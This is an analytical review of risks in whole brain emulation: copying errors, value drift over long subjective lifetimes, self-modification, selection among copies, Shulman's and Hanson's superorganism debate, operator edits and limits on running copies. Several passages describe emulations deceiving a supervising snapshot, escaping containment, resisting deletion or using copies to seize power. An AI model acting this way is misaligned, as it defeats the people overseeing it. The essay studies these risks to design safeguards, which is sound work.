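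These patients still know their families and can do their jobs, but they act differently when a reward is within reach. Whether their values have changed is less clear, because many hate what they are doing and hide it. But an emulation's good values are of little use to the people who depend on it if those values no longer govern its behaviour.

### Frontal damage and moral judgement

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant, known as EVR, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the operation to remove it. His memory was good and his measured intelligence stayed well above average, but he went bankrupt after going into business with a disreputable partner, could not keep a job and divorced twice. When researchers later questioned him about social and moral problems, he reasoned as well as anyone about what a sensible person should do, though he did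 not act that way in his own life.

Michael Koenigs and colleagues studied the same region more systematically in 2007. They gave dilemmas to six people with damage there on both sides of the brain, 12 with damage elsewhere and 12 with none. The groups gave similar answers to most of the problems. But the six were much more willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several others, for example by pushing a stranger in front of a runaway trolley. Their intelligence and knowledge of social rules were normal, but they used a different standard for judging what to do. This isn't simply a loss of morality, since some philosophers would approve too.

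The study covered only six people and had no record of how they would have answered before their injuries. Still, together with EVR's case, it is strong evidence that a person's values can change while memory and skill remain. People can lose tissue from some parts of the brain and stay much as they were, but losing it from other parts can change them severely, as in these cases. A few torn slices or a patch of bad tracing in the frontal lobes could change an emulation in the way the tumour changed EVR.

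### The missing body

A brain constantly receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut, and hormones through the blood. An emulation would receive only the signals and hormones that its developers simulated.

People who lose all movement and feeling below the neck generally remain the same people to themselves and their friends, especially after the initial shock. This suggests that character does not depend much on the limbs. But a spinal injury leaves most hormones in place, along with the vagus nerve, which connects the brainstem to the heart and gut without passing through the spinal cord. Paralysis is therefore a much smaller loss than having no body at all.

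Hormones matter more. People whose thyroid gland fails often become slow and depressed, and usually recover when they take the missing hormone. Testosterone may matter too, judging by the power experiments. An engineer could give an emulation average levels of both hormones, but that would not make it more like its original. Hormone levels also rise and fall with sleep, meals, stress and illness. If the program held them constant, the emulation might never feel the surge of stress that used to stop its original from taking reckless risks.

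How much of the body an emulation needs depends on what the body does for the mind. If the body only supplies inputs, modellers can leave out the organs and imitate the signals that reach the brain. The brain may adapt to small errors in these signals, as it adapts to an amputation. If some remembering or deciding happens outside the brain, modellers would have to scan and model the rest of the body too. There is little good evidence that this happens, and the stories of transplant patients who acquire their donors' tastes are anecdotes.

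### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Modellers who don't know how some part of the brain works could train a neural network to stand in for it, adjusting the network until the whole emulation behaved properly. This might be the quickest way to a working program, but it would also be likely to lose the original person's personality and values.

If modellers train an emulation to reproduce half a minute of brain recordings, many different update rules, which determine how the brain changes over time, would fit the recordings equally well, because they hardly affect what a brain does in so short a period. The training would settle on one of these rules, but nothing would favour the one the original brain used. The emulation could therefore seem convincingly human for thirty seconds, but behave a little oddly by evening and have a different personality within a month.

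Longer recordings would help, but training also has to reward the right behavior, and some behavior is hard to check. It is much easier to check whether an emulation solves a puzzle or answers politely than whether it resents a slight for as long as Anna would have, so training will tend to make the program more capable without making it any more like Anna. Training it to imitate her recorded speech doesn't fully solve this, because the program can learn her words without the motives behind them, like the language model trained on a diary.

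Training can also hide mistakes made elsewhere. If a trained network could make the "digital sphinx" walk with the wrong animal's brain, another could probably make up for a badly scanned frontal lobe, at least in situations the training covered.

Some uses of machine learning are much safer than others. When software traces nerve fibres in images, people can check its work against the same images. A program that estimates how many ion channels a neuron has, within limits known from living tissue, produces a model that still resembles the biology. The risk is greatest when a network handles the emulation's learning, because that determines what the emulation becomes.

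### Does every approximation drift?

Some critics think these problems have no solution. They argue that every emulation is an approximation, and that because a fever, a cold shower or a bad meal affects how people think, every detail a modeller leaves out will make the copy less like the person.

The usual reply is that people survive disturbances at the molecular level all the time. Moving from a clean room at 20°C to a dusty one at 21°C changes the state of nearly every molecule in a person's body, but they remain the same person. Whatever makes them who they are must therefore depend on features that these changes don't affect. Engineers can emulate a computer chip without mapping its atoms for the same reason.

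The reply does refute the demand for a perfect copy, but it shows only that people are robust to disturbances that human bodies regularly meet, such as dust, to which humans have had a very long time to adapt. A modeller's mistake could be of a kind that no brain has ever had to correct. Dopamine agonists, for example, make a small chemical change that humans did not evolve to handle, and they change many of the patients who take them.

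The reply also depends on what counts as the same person. Friends may say that a man is still himself after a stroke, even though he now shouts at waiters. That standard may be good enough for friendship, but if a thousand copies of him are going to manage other people, the change in his behavior matters more than whether he is the same person.

### How anyone would find out

Scanning destroys the brain, so nobody could compare the original with the emulation directly. Researchers would have to measure the person's personality and values thoroughly before the scan, and more than once, because people vary from week to week.

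In the placebo group of Knorr and colleagues' trial, the changes in 38 people's neuroticism scores over four weeks had a standard deviation of 10.5 points. One person's score fell by 21 points and another's rose by 27. If an emulation scored 20 points higher than its original had, the difference could therefore still be ordinary variation. But 20 points is also about the standard deviation between participants, so a single questionnaire could miss a very noticeable change of temperament.

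Repeating the test would help. If both took it *n* times and the sittings varied independently, the smallest difference that the researchers could detect with reasonable confidence would be about

1.96 × 10.5/√*n*

points. With ten sittings each, that is 6.5 points. The true figure would be higher, since people's moods can last for months and make neighbouring sittings alike.

Questionnaires could also miss changes in an emulation's personality if it answers as its original would have. Katherine Rankin and colleagues found in 2005 that people whose personality had changed through dementia tended to describe themselves as they had been before the illness. An emulation with its original's memories might sincerely describe itself as patient when it no longer was. Relatives would be better judges, though they might be biased by a strong wish to believe that the copy had worked.

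A serious trial would need several kinds of test.

| Test | What researchers need from the original | Minimum length | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private memories and old skills | Facts that the modellers never saw | Hours | Changed values |
| Personality ratings by the emulation and by relatives | Ten or more sittings | Weeks | Self-descriptions that are out of date |
| Repeated choices with real costs, such as dull safety checks or chances to cheat | The same choices, several times over | Months | Rare but serious acts |
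| Learning, habits and reactions to loss | Detailed records over years | Years | Any change slower than the trial |

EVR would have passed the first test easily and perhaps much of the second. The third test is the most informative for its length, provided the emulation doesn't know which choices count.

The gambling figures show why the last one has to be so long. Within five years, 51.5 per cent of patients who had taken agonists developed an impulse control disorder. If these disorders appeared at a steady rate, only about 1 in 80 patients would have developed one in the first month, so a month's trial of an emulation with a comparable fault would nearly always miss it. Running an emulation for five subjective years would cost about $350 million, even at five times natural speed.

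Relatives of the original could help to set the standard by judging conversations. Researchers could record twelve long conversations with the original over a year and withhold half of them from the modellers. The relatives would then try to tell the emulation's conversations from the withheld ones. If they did this no better than they could tell the original's good weeks from the bad ones, the emulation would be within the original's own range of variation, at least in conversation.

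Waking up as a computer program would change almost anyone's mood, so some difference from the original would be natural even after a perfect copy. One respondent to McKenzie and colleagues pointed out that a faithful copy of someone who had doubts about emulation should be unhappy to discover what it was, unless the person had come to terms with the idea beforehand. If a lifelong sceptic's emulation woke up delighted, that would be a reason to doubt the copy's accuracy.

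Researchers could also test how much uncertainty about the update rules matters without comparing emulations to the original person. They could start several emulations from the same scan, give each a different set of rules that fits the laboratory evidence, and run them all through the same simulated year. If one became reckless and another timid, at least one set of rules would be wrong, and the uncertainty would be too large to ignore. If they all stayed much alike, the uncertainty would matter less, though the sets of rules could still share a mistake.

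Researchers could do much of this testing first in mice. Some mice are bolder than others, so a laboratory could measure a mouse's boldness many times, teach it a maze, scan its brain and check whether the emulation was equally bold and remembered the maze. It could then move the food and compare how quickly the emulation and the mouse's living littermates learned the new route. The median neuroscientist in Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey expects a mouse emulation by about 2065 and a human one by about 2125, which would leave decades for such experiments.

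## How values could change once an emulation is running

An error-free copy would start with its original's values but might not keep them. Value drift is change in an emulation's values after it starts running. People go through something similar when they become more religious or lose interest in a cause. An emulation's values could drift because it lived for centuries or because its life was unlike any human life. The emulation or its operators could also alter its program. The mix of values in a population of emulations could shift even if no member changed its mind, because owners might make more copies of some emulations than of others.

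### A century of small changes

To measure how stable a trait is, psychologists test the same people twice and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 means the first scores don't help predict the second. Careless answers lower the correlation even when nobody has changed, so researchers have to correct it for measurement error.

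In *Personality over time* (Replication Index, 2021), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack makes this correction for studies going back to the 1930s. He puts the stability of adult personality at 0.98 over one year, 0.82 over ten years and 0.45 over forty. Most of those studies followed fairly privileged groups, but Atherton, Sutin and colleagues found roughly similar figures, from 0.66 to 0.80 over 12 years, among 1,110 Mexican-origin adults in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (2021).

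If the changes in each decade are independent of those in the decade before, the correlations multiply. A trait with a correlation of *r* from one decade to the next will, after *d* decades, have a correlation with its starting point of

*r*^*d*

If stability is 0.9 per decade, which is rather generous, it falls to 0.35 over a century. With Schimmack's figure of 0.82, it falls to 0.14. An emulation running at 100 times natural speed would live through that century in one calendar year. At five times natural speed, about the most that 2026 hardware might allow, it would take 20 years.

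An original who is two standard deviations kinder than average is kinder than about 98 per cent of people. With a correlation of 0.35, the best guess is that after a century her emulation will be 0.7 standard deviations above average, kinder than 76 per cent of people. There is a 23 per cent chance that it will be less kind than the average person. These figures assume that kindness follows a bell curve and that the average does not change. For the emulation of an original chosen at random, that chance would be 50 per cent, so careful selection would still help after a century, but much less than at the start.

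Values seem to be about as stable as personality. Jin (2010), in *Stability and change in values*, pooled long-term studies and found values more stable than personality traits, while *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found them nearly as stable as traits over three years. Some values may last much better than others. In 1955 the psychologist Lowell Kelly reported on engaged couples who had filled in a questionnaire about their values in the 1930s and again twenty years later. From his figures, Schimmack calculates a ten-year stability of 0.89 for religious values and 0.67 for social ones, which concern love of other people. A century of independent changes would reduce these to 0.31 and 0.02. The couples were an unusual group and had lived through a world war. But if the pattern holds more widely, concern for others, the main quality anyone would look for in a kind person to emulate,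 would fade fastest.

A correlation also misses any change that everyone shares. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average conscientiousness rose by about half a standard deviation and average extraversion fell by almost 0.8. Nobody knows how much of this change an emulation would share. If older people go out less because they tire easily, an emulation whose simulated body doesn't tire might stay just as outgoing. The surveys also don't cover anyone who has lived for 150 years, as an emulation might.

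### Whether part of a character is permanent

Multiplying the correlations assumes that everything about a person can change eventually. On a rival view, a share *m* of the differences between people never changes and only the rest drifts. The correlation after *d* decades is then

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *q*^*d*

where *q* is the correlation per decade for the changeable part. However long the person lives, the total never falls below *m*. In the last column of the table, half of a trait is permanent and *q* is 0.64, which gives the same 0.82 after one decade.

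| Subjective years | Calendar time at 5 times speed | Calendar time at 100 times speed | All changeable, 0.9 per decade | All changeable, 0.82 per decade | Half permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years | 5 weeks | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 4 years | 10 weeks | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 10 years | 6 months | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 20 years | 1 year | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 200 years | 10 years | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 | 0.50 |

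The last two columns hardly differ over twenty years, so most studies are too short to tell them apart. Testing people three times helps because, if everything can change, the correlation between the first and third tests should equal the product of the correlations between consecutive tests, even if people change faster at some ages than at others. In one study that Schimmack uses, researchers tested students at the start of college, at the end of it and at about 40. The correlations between consecutive tests were 0.68 and 0.62, which multiply to 0.42. The correlation between the first and third tests was 0.55, which suggests that part of the students' personality was more lasting than the simple model allows.

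The size of that part is uncertain. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, built a model to separate lasting from changing variation across many studies. Schimmack reports their estimate as over half in his review and as about 70 per cent in Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019). But in Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019), he notes that the model predicts equally high correlations over ten and twenty years for the oldest adults, while in a large American survey the twenty-year correlations were lower. The model therefore probably overestimates the permanent share.

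The longest studies also found low correlations. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared the answers that 1,795 Americans gave in high school with those they gave 50 years later. The average correlation was 0.31 after correcting for error, lower than any of the three figures for 50 years in the table. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) traced 174 Scots whose teachers had rated them around 1950, and found hardly any relation between those ratings and new ones made 63 years later.

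Both studies began in adolescence, when personality changes quickly, and Harris and colleagues had to compare teachers' opinions with those of the participants and their friends. An emulation of a 50-year-old should be steadier than these studies suggest, but it might not be much steadier than an emulation of a 30-year-old. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) found that stability kept rising until about age 50, but *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of 178,503 people, found little increase after 25.

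Even the part of a trait that is permanent in a human life may change in an emulation. Genes would keep influencing an emulation only as far as the modellers had built their effects into the program. Other lasting influences might include a marriage, a profession or a home town, and an emulation could lose all of those on its first day.

### Isolation and a slow outside world

An emulated woman running at 100 times natural speed would experience a month without a visit from her husband as more than eight years. Even at five times natural speed, she would live 90 years before a child born on the day she started running turned 18. She could slow down to natural speed whenever she talked to them, but her work would slow down too. She could also spend time with other emulations that ran as fast as she did. If most of them were copies of herself, she would seldom hear a different opinion, and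 groups of like-minded people tend to adopt more extreme views as they talk.

The nearest human cases are people who spend months cut off from everyone else. In a 2008 review of research on polar expeditions, Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld reported that crews often sleep badly, feel low and quarrel during the dark months, though many members say afterwards that the experience did them good. In the Mars-500 experiment, six men lived for 520 days in a mock spaceship in Moscow, with message delays like those on a real flight. Mathias Basner and colleagues reported in 2014 that one man had symptoms of depression nearly every week, while two others showed no signs of distress.

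Isolation may also affect the brain itself. Alexander Stahn and colleagues scanned nine people before and after 14 months at a German station in Antarctica. They reported in 2019 that the dentate gyrus, which helps to form memories, had shrunk by about 7 per cent on average. An isolated emulation with correct update rules might well suffer an equivalent loss.

Solitary confinement is much harsher. Craig Haney interviewed 100 prisoners in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay in California, and reported in 2003 that more than 80 per cent suffered from irrational anger and a similar share from social withdrawal. But when Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed prisoners in Colorado for a year, those in isolation mostly got no worse than those outside it. Other researchers have strongly criticised the Colorado data, and it is still unclear how much harm isolation does.

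These studies measured moods and symptoms rather than values. A man who leaves solitary confinement with a worse temper may care about the same people and causes as before. The people studied are also only loosely comparable to emulations. Polar crews are screened volunteers who know when they are going home, while prisoners are isolated against their will and many were already ill. An emulation could have company and pleasant surroundings, but it might have no release date, and its isolation could last longer than a human life. The safest inference is that isolation can change how some people treat others within a year, and that even careful screening does not reliably predict which people will change.

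### Self-modification

An emulation with access to its own program could copy itself, change something in the copy and see whether the copy thought better. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that such experiments could mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most of them to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make the copies more productive.

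Those few successes are the most dangerous changes, because an experimenter can test a copy's ability in an afternoon, while a change in its values might take years to show. The same brain systems often affect both. Stronger dopamine signals might help a mind learn quickly from success but also make it a gambler, like some of the Parkinson's patients. An emulation that kept every change that raised its test scores would sometimes change its values too. If one improvement in 50 noticeably affects values, and tests catch three quarters of these, then 0.5 per cent of improvements bring an unwanted change that the tests miss. After 100 improvements, the chance of at least one such change is 39 per cent.

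An emulation making itself cleverer often would not know how the change would affect its values. This weakens the common argument that a mind would refuse to change the values it cares about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, illustrates that argument with Gandhi, who would turn down a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Gandhi would refuse for that reason only if he knew what the pill did.

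Even foreseeable changes can add up. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less opposed to murder. Gandhi might accept, since he could do a lot of good with the money. But he would then be slightly less opposed to murder when he considered a second pill, and much less opposed by the fiftieth. He might find each step acceptable and still end up with values that would have horrified him at the start.

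The changes might also affect motivation directly. Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, predicts that some minds will learn to modify their own reward mechanisms to get more reward over time. He warns that a mind without a fixed purpose rooted in its basic drives can become nihilistic.

Alexander's remedy is to choose a limit in advance and attach a heavy penalty to crossing it. Emulations could also keep a snapshot from before the first change and give it a veto. The snapshot would judge the hundredth version by the original's standards. But a much cleverer descendant might deceive the snapshot or be too hard for it to understand. Another safeguard would be for the operators to make one change at a time and run each altered copy for several subjective years before adopting it.

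All of this takes time and computing power. Shulman warns that fierce competition might force emulations to accept risky changes to stay in business. If an alteration raised output but sometimes caused insanity or a change of values, emulations that declined it might no longer earn enough to pay for their hardware.

### Selection among copies

Competition could change the values of a population even if no individual emulation's values changed. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulations to descend from a few hundred people, because employers who can copy any worker will copy the best ones. He also expects owners to keep making copies, which are cheap, until wages fall to roughly the cost of the hardware. Emulations who wanted to work less than the job demands could not then cover that cost, leaving those who work nearly all the time and mostly don't mind.

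Selection of this kind can be very quick. Suppose devoted workers start as 1 per cent of the population, and that in each round their numbers grow *a* times as much as everyone else's. After *n* rounds, the ratio of devoted workers to others is

*a*^*n* / 99

If *a* is 1.5, they pass half of the population in round 12 and 99 per cent in round 23, without anyone in the example changing their mind. Hanson thinks the economy might double in a month. If a round takes that long, 23 rounds take less than two years. If *a* is 1.1, passing 99 per cent takes 97 rounds, or about eight years.

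Owners would also spread traits they had not chosen, as with the factory manager who skipped dull checks. The fastest worker's contempt for slow people could become the majority view within a few years.

### Whether copies would act as one

Shulman thinks selection would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. His argument starts from the fact that people work much better when they are rested and interested than when tired or bored. An operator could save an emulation in its best hour, start a fresh copy from that point for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on jobs shorter than an hour. But it works smoothly only if the copies accept deletion, since an emulation that wanted to live would try to escape.

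Some people might accept being deleted after an hour. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Someone who thinks this way might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts death for her country. If emulations of such people were more profitable, owners would copy them more, and their attitude to death would spread.

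His claim about close coordination depends on preventing drift. Copies of one person would normally diverge over time. If each had a correlation of 0.35 with its starting point after a century, and they changed independently, the correlation between any two of them would be 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.12. Members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced by fresh copies of the same snapshot. The operators could test that snapshot thoroughly, including with staged temptations, and then rely on the loyalty of a billion copies.

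Shulman sees both promise and danger in superorganisms made up of identical copies. The copies could staff an army, a police force and a civil service, and use that power to protect a liberal constitution or to maintain a permanent tyranny. Two hostile states could each supply copies to joint inspection teams, with regular resets so that no inspector took secrets home. But superorganisms might start wars that people would not. If a first strike would destroy the enemy completely but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers, the war would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival. A superorganism could replace the lost copies once it had built new hardware, and its members would think the loss no worse than their everyday deletions.

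Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agrees that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers do, but sees no reason to expect this to extend to a whole civilisation. Teams usually share values more closely than nations do. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may diverge, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Even shared values do not guarantee good coordination. Contracts could secure most of the gains that Shulman describes, because an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy would stop running when it could no longer pay.

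Hanson's best objection concerns learning. A copy that lasts an hour keeps its values partly because it has no time to learn much. If copies live longer and specialise, there may be no way to merge what they have learned back into one mind, and a single all-round version may do each job worse than a specialist. Shulman allows for new snapshots after a copy has learned a task, but each one may also preserve some drift. A superorganism would therefore have to give up some learning to keep its values stable. That would be a serious handicap in a competitive economy but a small one in routine work such as guarding prisoners or watching citizens, so Hanson's objection is less reassuring about tyranny than about business.

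Copies with the same values might still have conflicting aims. For example, two copies of a selfish man would each want the same house for himself. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that emulations who all put the individual first would make a poor superorganism, as would a group of psychopaths.

### Edits by whoever controls the computer

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, points out that anyone with access to the computer can erase or change the minds running on it, so computer security and personal safety are the same thing for an emulation. Operators don't yet know which connections hold a person's political opinions, but they could use snapshots to change those opinions by trial and error. They could start a copy and try an argument, a bribe or a threat on it. If that failed, they could delete the copy and try something else on a fresh one. Even if each attempt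 had a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 attempts would give a 95 per cent chance of finding something that worked.

At an hour each and the rental prices estimated earlier, the attempts would cost $6 million to $24 million. The surviving copy would remember only the conversation that persuaded it, and might believe it had changed its mind for good reasons.

Publishing a digital fingerprint of a stored snapshot could help protect it, because the fingerprint would no longer match if anybody altered the file. This doesn't work for a running emulation, because its connections change with every new memory. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour developing emulation openly. They argue that openness would make it safer if the computers can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if deep insecurity is unavoidable.

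Operators could prevent value drift by resetting an emulation to an earlier state. The same access would let them choose which earlier values to restore, so this safeguard depends on the operators being trustworthy.

### Drift or moral growth

Preventing all change in values would also prevent people from becoming better. John Newton captained slave ships in the early 1750s, and in 1788 he published a pamphlet against the slave trade. If operators had reset an emulation of the young captain every year, it would never have come to write such a pamphlet.

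Ordinary ageing may bring milder improvements. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found that people became less materialistic and less narrowly self-interested as they aged. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues followed a group of German peace activists for 18 years and a sample of the general population for 26. In both groups, concern for others grew while the desire for success and status declined. Attachment to order and tradition also grew, though not everyone would consider that an improvement.

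Neither the original person's approval nor the emulation's reliably distinguishes growth from corruption. People could leave instructions before their brains were scanned about which changes they would approve of, but those instructions could rule out moral improvements. John Newton, who captained a slave ship in 1750, might have disapproved of the abolitionist he had become by 1788. Asking the emulation after the change is no better, because most minds approve of the values they currently have. A copy that gave in to an operator's 300th attempt to change its values would therefore approve of the result.

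It is more useful to ask how the change came about. Newton had decades to think about what he had seen and done, and he gave reasons that other people could examine. A change in values right after a software update, or just before a sale to a new owner, would deserve suspicion whatever the new values were. The operators could also tell the emulation everything about how its views had changed and see whether it still held the new ones. If it learned that 299 failed attempts came before the argument that convinced it, it would have good reason to reconsider.

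Researchers could also use snapshots to start 20 copies from the same state, give them different companions, books and work, and compare their values after ten subjective years. If their values had changed in different ways, their circumstances would probably explain most of the change. If nearly all of them had separately rejected the same prejudice, for reasons that outsiders also found convincing, that would be some evidence of moral growth. But the copies could also independently reach the same wrong conclusion, because they would share their original's blind spots. If the original were vain, for example, each copy might decide that he should be in charge.

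## Choosing whom to copy and limiting what the copy may do

An emulation's developers can choose carefully whom to copy and limit what the copy can do. They would need to do both, because even a kind person's values may change over time, and the limits work only if people enforce them reliably.

### The proposed selection

Feygin and colleagues would choose the original in three stages. The project would first advertise as widely as it could afford. Applicants would give their age, background and medical history, write a short essay on why they want to be copied, and read a full description of the risks. They would have to be between 21 and 65. The lower limit is the highest age of majority in the world, and the upper one comes from the rules for American pilots. The project would turn away people with a history of stroke, serious brain injury or violent crime, and people with dementia or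 a diagnosis such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or narcissistic personality disorder. Researchers on the project and their relatives could not apply, since they might feel pressured to volunteer.

The remaining applicants would take tests of personality, values and intelligence. Feygin and colleagues want the tests to be a bit long and tedious, to put off anyone who isn't really interested. A small group would then live together with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed. The researchers would observe their behavior and teach them useful skills, and the candidates would have time to change their minds.

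The ideal candidate is friendly, charitable, averse to conflict and hopeful about humanity. For values, the paper uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which sorts the goals that guide people's lives into ten kinds.

| Value | What the person cares about | What Feygin and colleagues want |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | High |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people they know | High |
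| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | High |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | High |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | High |
| Power | Status and control over people | Low |
| Tradition | The customs of their culture or religion | Low |
| Conformity | Not upsetting or harming others, or breaking norms | No preference stated |
| Security | Safety and stability | No preference stated |
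| Hedonism | Pleasure | No preference stated |

Achievement, self-direction and stimulation are on the list because people who hold these values tend to be more satisfied with life, but satisfied people are not necessarily safe. Someone who loves excitement may take risks that others would avoid, while conformity, which includes holding back from acts that might hurt people, does not count in a candidate's favor. Schwartz's own research places achievement next to power and opposite benevolence, so people who score high on both achievement and benevolence may be hard to find. For a first emulation, it would be safer to look for benevolence and restraint and accept less ambition.

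Feygin and colleagues hope to copy several people from different cultures at once, partly so that the volunteers have company. They would prefer a team of AI safety researchers, who understand the risks and could deal with a copy that went wrong. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, gives another reason to copy such people. She and Shulman think emulation would not be a stable end point but might help people build safe AI. However, copied safety researchers would know how a dangerous mind might escape containment. A team from a single profession would also share many assumptions. And a careful project would employ many safety researchers, who would then be excluded by its rule against copying its own staff.

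### Astronauts and genome donors

Some of the paper's procedure comes from NASA, whose first astronauts were all volunteers with long experience of high-performance aircraft. For Gemini and Apollo, NASA set a maximum age of 34 and a maximum height of six feet. Recruits trained for a year, with about 570 hours of classes. The candidates' long stay with the researchers is meant to serve a similar purpose.

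NASA, though, was choosing people for work that resembled what they already did. A spacecraft has propulsion, electrical and hydraulic systems much like those of a fast jet, so a pilot's record was good evidence of how he would cope. No existing job resembles being a program that other people can speed up and copy. An astronaut's faults also endangered mostly the crew, and only until the end of a short flight. Choosing a person to emulate is easier in one respect, because developers can test a copy in confinement and, if it makes a mistake, restart it from a state saved the day before.

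The other main comparison is with the people who gave DNA to the Human Genome Project. These donors gained nothing personally and could not withdraw their DNA from the public database afterwards. The project barred its own laboratory staff from donating and recruited enough donors to hide whose DNA it had used. Feygin and colleagues accept that the person emulated could never be anonymous. They would consider asking close relatives for consent too, because the copy would remember the relatives' secrets. But a DNA sequence cannot act or care what happens to it, so the Human Genome Project never had to judge its donors' characters or consider whether it had duties to the sequence.

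Astronauts and DNA donors expected to survive, but scanning a brain at the necessary resolution destroys it. Feygin and colleagues nevertheless plan lifelong support for the original person. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* likens the procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Feygin and colleagues are looking for someone like a happy 30-year-old with close friends, who would have little reason to apply. The more likely volunteers are people dying of an illness that spares the brain and people who take enormous risks lightly.

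### What a test could catch

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1 per cent of them are dangerous. A test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous applicants but also rejects 10 per cent of the others.

| | Dangerous | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Passed | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |

Of those who pass, 20 in 8,930 are dangerous, or about 0.22 per cent. Someone picked at random from this group is four or five times less likely to be dangerous than a random applicant. In the earlier example where ordinary people are slightly risky too, the test would cut the chance of a grave act over five subjective years from 0.48 to 0.30 per cent. But if the developers picked 100 originals from those who passed, there would still be a 20 per cent chance that at least one was dangerous.

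More than nine tenths of the people the test rejects are harmless, which is a serious problem for an employer. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) warns that agencies using such a test might have to sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees to improve their chance of catching a threat. A project that needs only a few originals can use a much stricter test. If that test caught 95 per cent of dangerous people and rejected half of the harmless people, only 0.1 per cent of those who passed would be dangerous.

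The outcome also depends on who applies. If the hope of immortality or power raised the share of dangerous applicants to 5 per cent, 1.2 per cent of those who passed the original test would be dangerous. That is worse than choosing without a test from a population where 1 per cent are dangerous. A second test would help only if it caught people the first had missed. Two equally accurate and independent tests would cut the share from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, but the 20 people who lied their way through the first questionnaire might well do the same on the second.

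The 80 and 10 per cent are assumptions, and real tests may be less accurate. In the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the same council advised the American government not to rely on lie detectors to screen its employees. It found that the machines do much better than chance when investigators ask about a particular crime, but are too inaccurate for picking out spies among staff. Screening originals is harder because the candidates have not yet done anything wrong. Someone who would become a tyrant may sincerely believe that he never would, so a lie detector would miss him.

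A test can also make people careless. Stephen Fienberg, who chaired the council's committee, warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to neglect periodic security reviews, CBS News reported. Developers might likewise relax the limits on an emulation because the person it was copied from had passed every test.

### Predicting conduct under power

The experiments with real money give little reason to think that a test could predict how someone will use great power, since even the more honest leaders grew more selfish as their power increased. A long stay with the researchers would also be a poor test, because the candidates would have no power over anyone there and would be competing for a kind of immortality.

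Finding out how candidates have treated people who depended on them would be more useful. Developers could interview former employees, patients or pupils, including some the candidate had not suggested. The interviews would at least show how the candidate used a little power when no superior was watching, though someone commanding a thousand copies of themselves would have far more.

*3. Uploading*, part of an online series of essays on AI and ethics, argues that nobody could be trusted with superhuman abilities. It points out that having human desires is very different from caring about everyone else's, and that even very good parents are not as selfless as such power would require. Few autocrats have served their citizens well, though the essay concedes that autocrats may be a biased sample. Its examples are mostly emulations that have made themselves vastly more intelligent. A copy doing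 a narrow job at natural speed would have less power than many company directors, whom laws and auditors keep more or less in check. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to limit a copy to ordinary power than to reject every candidate.

Feygin and colleagues compare choosing whom to copy to deciding what sort of god people would like to have. They want the whole world to take part, but they advise against a popular election and expect a much less diverse group to do the work. They don't say who should decide. Whoever pays for the scan probably will, and a company may want a tireless worker while a government may want an obedient one. An independent panel with a veto would help, though its members might favour people like themselves. The panel should also be wary of Feygin and colleagues' preference for passive people, since a copy that hates conflict may do whatever its operator says.

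### Limits on the running copy

If selection can't guarantee a safe copy, limits on what the copy may do have to reduce the remaining risk. Each limit reduces some of the advantages that would magnify the copy's faults.

| Limit | What it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on speed | Decisions per calendar year, and the head start over people who might object | Quick results |
| A cap on copies | The spread of one person's faults | Cheap labour in many jobs |
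| Scheduled pauses | Subjective time without review | Average speed |
| Restricted access | The effect of each decision, and the power that comes from searchable records | Work that needs outside data, money or machines |
| Different people checking one another | Shared blind spots and willing accomplices | More chips and slower decisions |

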